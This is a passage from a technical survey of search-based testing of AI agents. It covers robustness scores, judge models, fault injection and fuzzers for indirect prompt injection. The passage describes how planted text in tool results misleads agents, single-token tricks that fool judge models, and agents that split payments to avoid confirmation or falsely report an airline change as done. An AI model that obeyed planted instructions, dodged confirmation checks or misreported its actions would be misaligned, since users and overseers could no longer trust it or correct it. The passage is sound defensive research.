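| D | 490 and 490, both unconfirmed, to pay one bill of 980 | 10 |

Run B breaks the rule by 10 euros. Run C has no unconfirmed transfers, so the minimum is over an empty set, which mathematicians define as plus infinity. A programmer might use a large constant instead. Either way, every run in which the agent confirmed all its transfers or paid nothing gets the same score. The search is then on a plateau, where small changes to the input don't change the score.

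A worse problem is that the finite scores can approach zero even when the search is not approaching a failure. Suppose the search raises an invoice from 20 euros to 499 and the agent pays it each time without asking. The score falls from 480 to 1, and it does so both for a careless agent that would also pay 501 without asking and for a careful one that would ask for confirmation at that amount. At 501, the careless agent scores −1 and the careful agent scores infinity.

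A transfer of 499 euros is closer to the limit than one of 20, but the agent is no closer to misbehaving. The car is different because the same engine and physics produce speeds of both 104 and 123, so a run that nearly breaks the limit is evidence about what slightly more throttle would do. The amount of a transfer mostly depends on the invoice. There are exceptions, such as an agent that adds a 10-euro fee after checking the limit, so amounts just below 500 are worth testing, but a tester can try those directly, without a search. The score can also miss bad behavior. Run D passes even though the agent split a bill to avoid confirmation, which is arguably worse than what it did in run B.

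A better score would measure how likely the agent is to skip confirmation. One option is to run each scenario ten times and count the runs in which it does. If adding an urgent message from the user's boss raises the count from zero to two, that suggests the message makes the agent more likely to skip confirmation. This method needs ten times as many runs, though, and the count will usually stay at zero if the agent skips confirmation only once in a thousand runs.

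### Scores made of steps

Testers can also divide the path to a failure into stages. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a search for harmful agent behaviour in which a judge model assigns each trace a level from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the agent refused or called no tools, level 1 that a tool call failed, level 2 that the agent carried out part of the harmful action, and level 3 that it completed the critical steps. A search can then rank a scenario that reached level 2 above one that ended in a refusal, even though neither reached the full failure. The levels are coarse, but they describe what the agent did.

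Elkoussy and Perez's compliance score, the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, also changes in steps. They used it to train a model, but a falsifier could instead look for scenarios that lower it. The main difficulty is choosing the weights. With poorly chosen weights, the search may collect runs that break many trivial rules and miss one that breaks an important rule.

A third approach measures distance between meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text or an image, so that similar items usually get similar numbers. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) builds a full robustness score on embeddings. Its basic statement is that an observation lies within a distance ε of some reference, and the score is ε minus the actual distance. As in STL, "and" takes the minimum over the statements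 it joins, and "always" takes the minimum over time. This gives a score even when there is no physical quantity to measure. But "I have confirmed the payment" and "I have not confirmed the payment" may well have similar embeddings, so the score may not show how close an agent is to a failure.

### STELLAR and the in-car assistant

Partial scores make more sense when an answer can be partly right, as with a restaurant recommendation. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested two assistants that recommend places to drivers, one built on open data and the other an industrial system from BMW. They also tested how language models respond to unsafe requests. These systems answer single requests, so they are simpler than agents that make long series of tool calls.

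STELLAR describes each request by features such as the type of venue, the minimum rating and the amount of slang. A language model turns the features into a sentence, and the assistant answers it. The search keeps a population of 20 tests, combines features from tests with low scores, changes some at random and repeats. For the navigation assistants, it scores each test with two fitness functions, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

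A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, sets the response score by grading whether the reply is relevant (weight 0.55), is concise (0.3) and offers a next step (0.15). Sorokin and colleagues derived the weights from the ratings of ten participants from BMW, who also marked each reply as acceptable or not.

An ordinary program computes the content score by comparing the user's constraints with the venue the assistant found. For an ordered quantity such as a rating, it takes the numerical distance. For a category, it checks for an exact match, and for free text it measures the distance between embeddings. Each constraint contributes one minus its distance, and the venue type counts double. If the assistant returns several venues, the program uses the highest score among them. If no suitable venue exists and the assistant returns none, it gets the full score, so the search is not rewarded for making impossible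 requests. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4, and the assistant finds a Chinese restaurant with the same rating. The venue type contributes 2, the cuisine 0 and the rating 1. If the program divides by the total weight of 4, the content score is 0.75, which just passes. A graded score therefore shifts some of the difficulty of writing a specification to choosing weights and thresholds.

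STELLAR favours tests that no other test beats on both of its scores, instead of adding the scores together. This avoids the scale problem, where one part of a formula outweighs another. The safety questions have only one score, the judge model's rating of each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Sorokin and colleagues used a range because they thought a yes-or-no verdict wasn't enough to guide the search. Afterwards, the same model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each test.

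Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random sampling, a method that covers combinations of four features at a time and, for safety only, an earlier tool called ASTRAL. Each run had two hours for safety or three for navigation, and included about 1,000 tests. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times, and up to 4.3 times, as many failures as the other methods. GPT-5-Chat had the lowest failure rates, failing 27 per cent of STELLAR's safety tests and 24 per cent of its navigation tests.

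Those failures are not rare, so the experiment shows that a graded score can help a search find more failures when there are already many to find. It is weaker evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 runs. An expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems reviewed nine types of failure in the BMW assistant and found all of them realistic. Earlier testing had missed two of them. In one, a distorted word made the assistant misread what the driver wanted, and it replied that it could not find "ae supermarket". In the other, it told the driver to apply the filter "payment:card".

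### Rewarding failures that differ from earlier ones

A search that only lowers a score tends to return to the place where it last succeeded, and a hundred rewordings of one misunderstood request reveal little more than the first. A follow-up paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026), added a third score, the embedding distance between a new request and the nearest failing request in an archive. The search tries to raise this score while lowering the others. It also replaces some of its passing tests with new ones. In the "greedy" version, it samples a batch of candidates for each replacement and takes the one farthest from the archive.

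They ran more than a million tests on five systems, including two in-car assistants that control windows, lights and heating. A program scores these two assistants by comparing the state of the car after the request with the state the user wanted, and by checking that nothing else changed. Because they change the state of the car, they are closer to agents than the restaurant finder is. The table shows results for four of the systems with GPT-4o as the underlying model. "Types" is the share of all failure clusters that each method reached when equal numbers of failures were sampled from each method.

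| System | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: greedy | Failures: random | Types: STELLAR | Types: greedy | Types: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 216 | 114 | 77 | 58% | 69% | 76% |
| Navigation, open | 47 | 42 | 22 | 70% | 88% | 81% |
| Navigation, BMW | 152 | 134 | 103 | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Car control, open | 82 | 43 | 19 | 42% | 44% | 49% |

As intended, the extra score led the greedy version to find a wider range of failures than plain STELLAR, though fewer in total. Across all systems and models, it reached 78 per cent of the failure types, against 72 per cent for STELLAR. Random sampling also reached 78 per cent, but these percentages compare equal numbers of failures, and the greedy search finds more failures than random sampling does. Someone who reads every failure from a two-hour run will therefore probably see more types with the greedy search.

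On BMW's car-control prototype, guided search gave a significant advantage with only one of three models. Failures were uncommon enough to leave room for guided search to do better. With GPT-5, random sampling found about 32 failures in a run of roughly 900 tests, and the two diversity-guided versions found 31 and 29. A sensible score, such as the comparison of car states, can evidently fail to direct the search usefully.

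### Counting verdicts instead of measuring distance

Pass-or-fail verdicts become more informative when a search adds them up by type of test. A single pass doesn't show where to look next, but if an agent fails four of ten tests with fake tool results and none of ten with rude users, the totals suggest trying more fake tool results. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that works this way. One model, the Challenger, writes the tests, a second model or agent is the target, and a third model acts as judge. The system sorts the tests into 12 risk categories.

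CART often chooses a category by Thompson sampling. For each category, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), where n is the number of tests so far and f is the number of failures, and it picks the category with the highest draw. The draws average 0.42 for a category with four failures in ten tests and 0.08 for one with none in ten. For a category with one test and no failures, they average 0.33 and vary widely, so CART still tries it now and then. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category and found no failures. The 13th found one, and 58 of the last 87 tests went to the two weakest categories.

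CART also computes a risk score from severity, the number of people or systems affected, reproducibility and the judge's confidence. Every passed test scores zero, so within a category the score doesn't distinguish near misses from other passes. Only the Challenger could notice that a test came close to failing, because it reads excerpts of recent responses and the judge's reasons.

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replaying stored test cases unchanged. They ran CART for 3,200 rounds on tool-using agents, with simulated files, email and shell commands. Replay found almost no failures, while CART found a substantial number for every target. The gap was larger than in either of their two sets of text-only tests. In a separate experiment with the text-only target Kimi K2.6, they tried all 49 pairings of seven Challengers with seven judges. Failure rates were 0 to 5.5 per cent with replay,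 depending on the judge, and 8.1 to 77 per cent in the adaptive runs.

These figures measure what the search found, not how often the target fails in use. They also don't show how much the feedback contributed. A capable model produced the replayed cases by rewriting CART's tests, with earlier results as a guide. A Challenger that rewrote every case without seeing any results would have separated the effect of the rewriting from that of the feedback. The choice of Challenger accounted for 74 per cent of the variation among the 49 pairings, which suggests that good rewriting matters a great deal.

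### A language model with a true robustness score

Physical systems can be used to study how a language model searches when the score is not in doubt. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) had GPT-5 models propose inputs for the system models used in the ARCH competition. After each simulation, the language model received the robustness score and proposed one new input. Its prompt included the ten most recent attempts.

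The prompt can also include the critical time, the moment that determined the score. For "always below 120", this is the moment of highest speed. For "A and B", it is the critical time of whichever part has the lower score. In one run of the transmission model, full throttle at the start and none afterwards brought the car to a top speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds, for a score of about 0.4. The score shows that the attempt nearly succeeded, and the critical time shows that the car needed slightly more speed at second 20, which suggests keeping the throttle open. Full throttle throughout brought the car to 120.2, breaking the limit.

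Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added information to the prompt in stages, using the small model GPT-5-nano and at most 100 simulations per trial. Each cell below gives the number of successful trials out of ten and the mean number of simulations in those trials. The second requirement is the one on engine speed and road speed, where the score gets stuck on the engine part.

| The prompt contains | Speed limit | Engine and road speed | A chain of cars |
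|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered inputs and the score | 9; 25.2 | 7; 42.6 | 10; 12.0 |
| Also signal names and the requirement | 10; 1.4 | 9; 33.9 | 5; 59.0 |
| Also the output signals | 10; 1.4 | 10; 15.3 | 4; 49.5 |
| Also the critical time | 10; 1.2 | 10; 9.7 | 7; 29.0 |

For the speed limit, almost all of the improvement came from the names, which supports the common-sense explanation of GLLMPro's perfect result. On the harder engine requirement, every addition helped, and the critical time cut the number of simulations by about a third. But on the chain of cars, the model did best with numbers alone, perhaps because the names led it to a plausible but wrong strategy. Adding the critical time helped there too, recovering some of the loss.

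With the stronger GPT-5-mini, the method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements against the best tools from the 2025 competition. On six of the 21, it succeeded at the first attempt in every trial, before the model had received a score, so the score can't have contributed to those results. It never succeeded on two requirements about gears. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and the model faces the same plateau as the search over confirmed payments. FReaK, a tool that searches a learned approximation of the system, solved both in fewer than ten simulations on average.

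For agents, the nearest equivalent of the critical time is probably a pointer to the step in the trace that produced the lowest score. That step might be the third transfer, of 480 euros, which the agent made straight after the user wrote "just get it done". A language model running the search could respond to this description by trying a more impatient user, whereas a numerical optimiser could not interpret it. The pointer could help even where the score is a poor guide to behaviour.

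### When the score comes from a judge

A program can compute 120 minus the speed without any judgement, but most scores for agents come at least partly from a judge model, which can be wrong. The objection is that a search for runs the judge scores badly will find the judge's errors as well as real failures, and will keep producing more of whichever is easier to find.

Even an accurate judge can have this problem when failures are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs are real failures, and that a judge catches them all but also flags 5 per cent of the good runs. It then reports 69 failures, of which 49, or 71 per cent, are false. If a search builds its next tests from these 69, and the false ones share a cause, such as a phrase that the judge misreads, the search can reproduce that cause indefinitely.

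Judges can have very simple weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted as correct up to 35 per cent of answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon. Newer judges may resist this trick, but *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a test of 15 attacks on 12 judge models that found broad vulnerability, worse for tasks such as translation than for mathematics. A search doesn't need to be given any of these tricks in advance, since it only has to come across one and keep it.

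The evidence on how much this distorts actual searches is mixed. In the most reassuring study, *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that make language models produce offensive text, scoring the responses with Perspective, a commercial classifier for toxic comments. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists then rated a sample of the responses from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Responses to the original prompts averaged 1.6 and responses to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5, so the search had found real toxicity.

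*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' scores with human labels and found that when a search draws many samples, one positive verdict from a judge is weak evidence of a real failure. It also found that once the searches had got past the models' refusals, continued optimisation did not make the content more harmful.

One remedy is to have people check a sample of the outputs the judge flagged and correct the total accordingly. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) does this and finds that the gains from optimisation are smaller after correction but do not disappear. If people confirm 60 per cent of the flagged outputs, a case with one flagged output counts as 0.6 of a success, and a case with three counts as 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. This calculation is valid only if the judge's errors are independent. If a search has found one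 weakness in the judge and used it three times, the errors are not independent and the corrected figure will be too high.

Another remedy is to have other models review the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues had six models review 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi played all three roles, and the reviewers agreed with 98.9 per cent of them. But the reviewers were also language models and may make the same mistakes as Kimi. STELLAR's final check is weaker still, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, both guides the search and gives the final verdict. Sorokin and colleagues validated the model on 1,000 existing question-and-answer pairs, where its F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) was 0.79. It could do worse on the tests that STELLAR selects, because the validation pairs did not come from a search for its mistakes. A fairer check would sample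 tests from the end of a search.

Developers can also retrain the judge on the tricks that fooled it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that after such training, judges had an error rate close to zero on near-empty answers. A new search may still find tricks that the training didn't cover.

It is safest to let a judge steer the search and have a program confirm failures wherever possible. For the payment agent, a judge could rate how close the agent seemed to come to skipping confirmation, while the verdict depends only on the recorded transfers and confirmations. An error by the judge then wastes some runs but cannot create a false failure. Programs have errors too, especially when a language model writes them. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) generated checking programs for 30 file-handling tasks and kept each one fixed while a search used it to improve an agent.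 The programs gave the right verdict on all 141 test states generated along with them, but on only 113 of 122 states that agents had produced.

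## What the tester changes: requests, tool results and injected faults

A search uses scores to choose which inputs to build on, but the tester still has to decide what the search may change. For the transmission model, any setting of the two pedals within their ranges is admissible, meaning the tester will count any failure it causes as real.

Some models need tighter limits on their inputs. Few drivers press both pedals to the floor at once, for example, so a tester might rule that combination out. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) points out that a failing input is useless if it breaks such a constraint.

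A tester can change at least five things when testing an agent, none of which is a number within a range. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to move a flight to Tuesday the 14th.

| What changes | Example | Admissible if |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The customer writes "the 14th" instead of "Tuesday" | The same final booking would satisfy the customer |
| Tool documentation | The description of the search tool omits the date format | Real descriptions have gaps like this |
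| A tool result | The search returns only half of the flights | A real tool could return it, and the agent still has an acceptable response |
| Stored data | The notes on the booking contain text from a stranger | A stranger could have put it there, and the agent might read it |
| The timing of a failure | The connection drops just after the airline saves the change | A real system could fail at that point |

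### Rewording the request

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents on reworded requests. If two versions of a request call for the same final state, the agent must pass the same check on both, whatever steps it takes and however it phrases its answer. This metamorphic relation compares final states instead of texts. Light rewordings replace words with synonyms, change date formats or reorder the user's conditions. Medium ones also add irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through.

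Gupta tested reworded requests on 20 tasks in four simulated settings: scheduling, travel, customer support and an online shop. The success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9 per cent with the original wording to 88.1 per cent with medium rewording. Some of that drop may have occurred because the paraphrases, which a language model wrote, changed the meaning of the requests. Changes in meaning caused most of the false alarms that Cho and colleagues found.

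### Tool documentation and ToolFuzz

An agent learns what a tool does from its documentation, which is often a few sentences and a list of arguments. If the documentation leaves something out, the agent may misuse a tool that works correctly. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such gaps automatically.

Hours of fuzzing with AFL, which mutates raw bytes, produced no realistic scenario. An agent's user writes a request in ordinary language, and the model composes the tool's arguments from the request and the documentation. AFL may find bytes that crash the tool, but no sensible request would lead a model to send them. ToolFuzz therefore limits its inputs to requests that someone might plausibly make.

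ToolFuzz looks for requests that make a tool crash or return an error. It works backwards from the error:

1. A fuzzer tries arguments on the tool directly until one causes an error. It draws on a library of realistic made-up data instead of random bytes.
2. As a sanity check, ToolFuzz tells the agent to call the tool with exactly that argument.
3. A language model reads the tool's description and writes requests that a user might make and that would lead to the same call.
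4. The agent receives these requests, and ToolFuzz records whether the tool fails.

ToolFuzz also looks for requests that lead to a wrong answer without any error message. A language model writes a template such as "Find [venue] in [city]" and fills the gaps with synonymous phrases, such as "SF" and "San Francisco". The resulting requests should all produce the same tool call and result. ToolFuzz flags them only if the calls differ, the results differ and a judge model finds the agent's answers implausible. The judge compares the agent's answers with the majority view among a language model's answers to the same requests.

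Milev and colleagues compared ToolFuzz with asking GPT-4o to write troublesome requests. They used 32 public tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 tools of their own. They also read every request flagged for a wrong answer to check whether the answer was wrong.

| Method | Requests tried for tool errors | Distinct tool errors | Requests tried for wrong answers | Flagged | Really wrong |
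|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the documentation | 28,824 | 38 | 7,308 | 124 | 11 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and source code | 20,440 | 42 | 9,701 | 178 | 15 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 |

ToolFuzz found about as many tool errors as the other methods with a small fraction of the requests. Its advantage on wrong answers is much larger, but 46 per cent of the requests it flagged were false alarms, although the abstract describes the false positive rate as low. The 622 requests also come in groups of near-synonyms, so a single gap in the documentation can account for many of them.

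One gap was in the description of a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. The description didn't mention PubMed's special syntax for dates. When asked for cancer papers from 2020 that used RNA technology, the agent searched for "cancer RNA technology 2020" and got a paper from September 2024. After Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the description, the agent wrote a correct query.

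They also had a language model use the failing requests to rewrite the documentation. On a set of file-management tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent using one toolkit from 22.2 to 33.4 per cent. Most of that gain didn't depend on the fuzzing, since a rewrite based only on the old documentation and the source code reached 31.9 per cent. The failing requests helped more with a tool for shell commands, where success rose from 21.5 to 30.4 per cent, compared with 25.4 per cent for the better of the two rewrites made without them.

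A tester can also edit documentation on purpose. *AgentAssay* (2026) lists three changes: removing a tool, reordering the list of tools and adding misleading information to a description. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) imitates how tools change between versions. Some of its edits change only the descriptions, while others change the parameters or the tools themselves. Reordering the list should make no difference. If the tester removes the only tool that can finish a task, the agent should say that the task is impossible. An agent that believes a false description is at fault only if something else it could see contradicted that description.

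### Hostile results and planted text

When tools return false information, the tester has to decide how much an attacker may control. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTEMKIN, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the results. The attacker can change what the tools return but not the agent's instructions or its model. POTEMKIN alters stored copies of real results, using a fixed random seed to select the changes, so a tester can repeat them exactly.

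In more than 11,000 runs, five models from 2024 either checked claims against search results or followed citations from paper to paper. When five of the ten passages were false, 36 to 76 per cent of the models' verdicts were wrong, compared with 5 to 15 per cent when none were. These figures exclude runs in which the model declined to give a verdict, which seems right because the agents had no independent source to check against and declining was an honest response.

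In the citation tests, fake papers sent agents into loops. GPT-4o entered a loop in 94.6 per cent of runs and Llama-3 in 5.6 per cent. However, only eight of Llama-3's runs used the tools enough to count as a test, and seven of those entered a loop, so Zhan and colleagues treat Llama-3 as untested.

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for places where an attacker could leave text for an agent to find. Their test environments are programs written by language models, each with its own data and tools. The same call therefore always has the same effect, which isn't guaranteed when a model makes up each tool result. A data field counts as such a place if it holds free text, some tool can write to it, and the agent reads it during the task. Checking the last condition requires trial runs. Of 51 environments set aside for testing, 28 had at least one such field.

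Mou and colleagues let the attacker use the same tools as the agent. This is generous to the attacker, since a stranger can email a company but usually can't edit its records. The attacks worked better when the agent met the planted text early in its task and at the end of a tool result. The way the instruction was presented mattered even more. GPT-5 fell for between 1 and 59 per cent of the attacks, depending on which of six generic presentations was used. Fuzzers of injected instructions exploit this sensitivity.

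### Ordinary faults and their timing

Fault injection means deliberately making a tool fail or return wrong data to see how the agent responds. Such faults can occur without an attacker, because networks and software fail on their own. ReliabilityBench includes brief timeouts, dropped connections and refusals when the agent makes too many calls. It can also return data that is incomplete, out of date, empty or in a changed format. For each fault, Gupta specifies how often it occurs and whether retrying can succeed.

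Gupta ran 80 trials with each of four fault settings. The agents succeeded in 79 trials with timeouts only, 78 with incomplete data, 77 with a mixture and 75 with refusals for too many calls. Gupta concludes that refusals do the most damage, and agents did sometimes abandon a task instead of trying again. But the best and worst settings differ by only four trials, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The difference between two agent designs could easily be chance too. The simpler one recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reviews its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52.

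ReliabilityBench's timeouts are also easier to handle than many real ones. Its published algorithm returns the error message without running the tool, so a booking that times out has never gone through and retrying is always safe. In a real system, the booking may already have gone through, like the payment in the earlier timeout example.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) makes timing part of the test by defining ten classes of fault and the points at which each may occur. The classes include a crash just before an action takes effect and a crash just after. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through different versions of a harness, so the experiment tested the harness and not the model's decisions.

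In 200 trials with a crash and a repeated request, three simple harnesses each carried out the action twice in 117 trials, while the full version never did. The full version gives each action an identifier, so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat, and after a crash it asks that system whether the action took effect. When Xu removed only the check after a crash, the harness still never repeated the action. But in all 100 crashes known to have come after the action took effect, it couldn't tell whether the action had happened, which a count of duplicates alone would not have shown.

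### Faults taken from bug reports

A tester can inject almost any fault, so the choice needs some justification. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) requires each fault to be a plausible operational failure and to leave evidence in the recorded run. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues went further in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), basing their mix of faults on what developers report. They studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

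GPT-4o sorted 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of 1,774 collections of MCP tools. Of these, 13,824 described a failure clearly enough to use. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 and largely agreed with each other. The mixture then followed the frequency of each kind of report:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message | 71.2% |
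| Incorrect output | A result with about a third of its words or values replaced | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Nothing, because the call never returns | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Data of the wrong type | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The correct result, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A result with a few characters changed | 1.4% |

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault affects every later call, a transient one affects a single call, and an intermittent one comes and goes. Permanent faults make up 91.3 per cent of the mixture, probably far more than agents meet in practice, since people tend to report a tool that stays broken and ignore one that fails for a second. Iannillo and colleagues call the mixture a stress profile because it reflects which failures developers report, not how often tools fail.

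The experiments covered two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. There were 1,350 runs, including repetitions and two kinds of fault-free run for comparison. A judge model scored task completion out of 10, and the average score fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them.

The experiment found no benefit from size within one family of models. The larger model finished 91.1 per cent of its runs with faults, and the smaller one finished 95.6 per cent. The larger model also did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The average scores imply that the models kept only about 0.40 of their fault-free performance, so an interval this wide can't rule out a large advantage for either model.

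The design also makes a benefit hard to detect. A permanent fault starts with the first tool call and affects every tool. In the most common case, weighted at 65.6 per cent, every call in the run returns an error, so no model of any size can get real data. One agent told its user that the map search was unavailable, offered to try another approach, and scored zero. Another converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.3. The scores therefore partly measure whether a task can be done without tools.

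A test of recovery is fairer if the agent has some way to recover. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for not controlling the type of fault, how long it lasts and whether the agent has another way to reach its goal.

Wrong data that looks normal seems to cause agents more trouble than an error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents with twelve types of fault. The agents passed 92 per cent of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly but only about 48 per cent of those with poor-quality data. Iannillo's earlier experiment in *ChaosLLM* found a similar difference between subtle and obvious errors. When a tool's result was slightly wrong, agents gave a wrong answer in 24 of 45 runs, according to the results table (26 in the text). When the result was obviously garbled, agents often ignored the tool and worked out the answer themselves, which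 helped keep wrong answers to 7 of 45 runs.

### An airline change that was never stored

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change a flight. The agent calls the airline's update tool, which reports success, but an injected fault has stopped the change from reaching the database. If the agent looks up the reservation, it will find the old flight.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of this test. In one, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed before looking up the reservation. In the other, it looks up the reservation first, receives the old flight details and still tells the customer that the change went through. The customer hears the same false statement both times, but the agent in the second run ignored evidence it already had.

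To separate such cases, He and colleagues record when the agent first sends a message or makes a tool call that depends on the affected fact. Evidence against the false report can arrive before this first use, after it or never. An agent "adopts" the fault if it ever relies on the false report as true.

They therefore accept a fault only if the agent could find contrary evidence through some permitted sequence of tool calls before it uses the fact. This rule excludes traps like the payment timeout, which left the agent no way to check. It ensures that the agent could have found the evidence, though the agent may not have done so.

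SSCBench uses the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench and has four fault operators, each applied to 30 cases. One suppresses a flight change while reporting success. The other three change a tool's result to show an earlier return date for a trip, a different payment type or a different option for an ordered item. Five agent configurations, each with a different model, made 1,191 runs with faults. Each configuration had to solve a task without a fault before it faced the faulty version.

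The table covers the first run of each configuration on each flight-change case, 141 runs in all.

| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

Agents adopted the fault in 101 of these runs. They never saw contrary evidence in 57 of them, saw it before first use in 17, and saw it after first use in 27.

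Agents believed the false success message in 72 per cent of runs, but how often they ignore evidence can be measured only in the 57 runs where contradicting evidence arrived in time. Agents believed the message in 17 of those, or 30 per cent. They believed it in all 84 remaining runs, as expected, since nothing they had seen contradicted the tool.

The distinction also affects what a developer should repair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the fault every time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked at the reservation again, so it needs to start checking. GPT-5.6 Terra usually checked, but only after telling the customer that the change was complete, so it needs to check before it replies.

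Evidence of a fault may have no effect even when the agent receives it in time. When the fault moved a return date to before the outbound flight, the same record still showed that flight. Every agent's input therefore contained the contradiction from the start, yet agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs.

Reading only the final message can also mislead a tester. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence of the failed flight change came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. A tester might count these runs as successes, although the customer had already heard that the flight was changed. In another 17 runs, the agent had the evidence in time but accepted the false claim anyway, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the claim at the end.

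### One fault, several test conditions

A tester who injects a fault fixes only some of the disturbances before the run, whereas in falsification the tester fixes them all. The agent chooses which tools to call, and therefore which evidence it sees. Suppressing one flight change, for example, creates several test conditions, and the agent's behaviour determines which of them a run tests.

The timing of evidence can vary even when the model is held constant. For the three configurations with repeated runs, He and colleagues grouped the repetitions of each case and found that the evidence arrived at different stages in 11 of 89 groups. Small changes to the interface can have a much larger effect. In one comparison, removing a cue to read the reservation again reduced the runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to none, while adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

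The agent also affects how many faults it meets. In the MCP experiment, 55 of the 450 runs meant to contain faults had none, 29 of them because the agent never called a tool. Permanent incorrect output made up 12.5 per cent of the fault mixture but 28.9 per cent of the faults that occurred. Iannillo and colleagues explain that the altered results looked like successes, so agents kept calling the tools and received more altered results.

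This complicates a search, because a new request that raises the failure rate may have made the agent check less often or made it disregard what it found. The tester could distinguish the two by counting runs separately according to when the evidence arrived, but would need more runs and a reliable way to locate the first use in each trace.

General-purpose judge models are poor at locating the step where an agent first relies on false information. He and colleagues gave a judge model the details of each fault and asked it to find that step. It named the exact step in only 49 per cent of the runs where human reviewers had located one. It also wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent had not adopted the fault. The team's own procedure, which applies rules written for each fault, agreed with human reviewers about the timing of the evidence in 66 of 70 runs.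 A tester who adds a new kind of fault would have to write rules for it too.

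## Fuzzing guided by the tools an agent calls

Greybox fuzzers for ordinary software usually judge whether a run is new by its branch coverage, meaning the parts of the code it reached, but this works poorly for agents.

Branch coverage would rise the first time an agent used each tool and then hardly move, because very different actions can execute the same lines of the agent's code. Suppose a bank's agent pays a user's bill in one run, and in another reads a planted email and sends the same sum to a stranger. Both times the harness sends the conversation to the model, reads the reply, looks up the payment tool and calls it. The runs differ because of a decision inside the model, which is arithmetic on a very large set of numbers and has no branch for obeying the email. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that executes the same code of its own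 whether it reads a file or changes it.

Researchers have therefore looked for other signals to guide the search. The simplest is whether an attack succeeded. A more informative one is the list of tools the agent called, and a third is how close untrusted data came to a dangerous operation in the tools' code.

### Black-box fuzzing with success counts

A black-box fuzzer works only from the result of each run. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for indirect prompt injection. This fuzzer builds on GPTFuzzer, a 2023 tool that used a similar search to find prompts that make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse.

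AgentVigil's seeds are templates for planted text, with gaps for the user's task and the attacker's goal. A template can therefore be tried on many combinations of task and goal, which turns a yes-or-no verdict into a fraction. The score of a template is

score = s/m + C₁ · b/m

where m is the number of combinations tried, s is the number of successes, and b is the number of successes on combinations that no earlier template had beaten. The constant C₁ sets the value of breaking new ground. If a template succeeds on 6 of 20 combinations, 2 of them for the first time, and C₁ is 1, it scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

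Always mutating the template with the highest score would neglect templates that the fuzzer has barely explored. AgentVigil instead picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound:

score + C₂ · √(ln(N + 1) / n)

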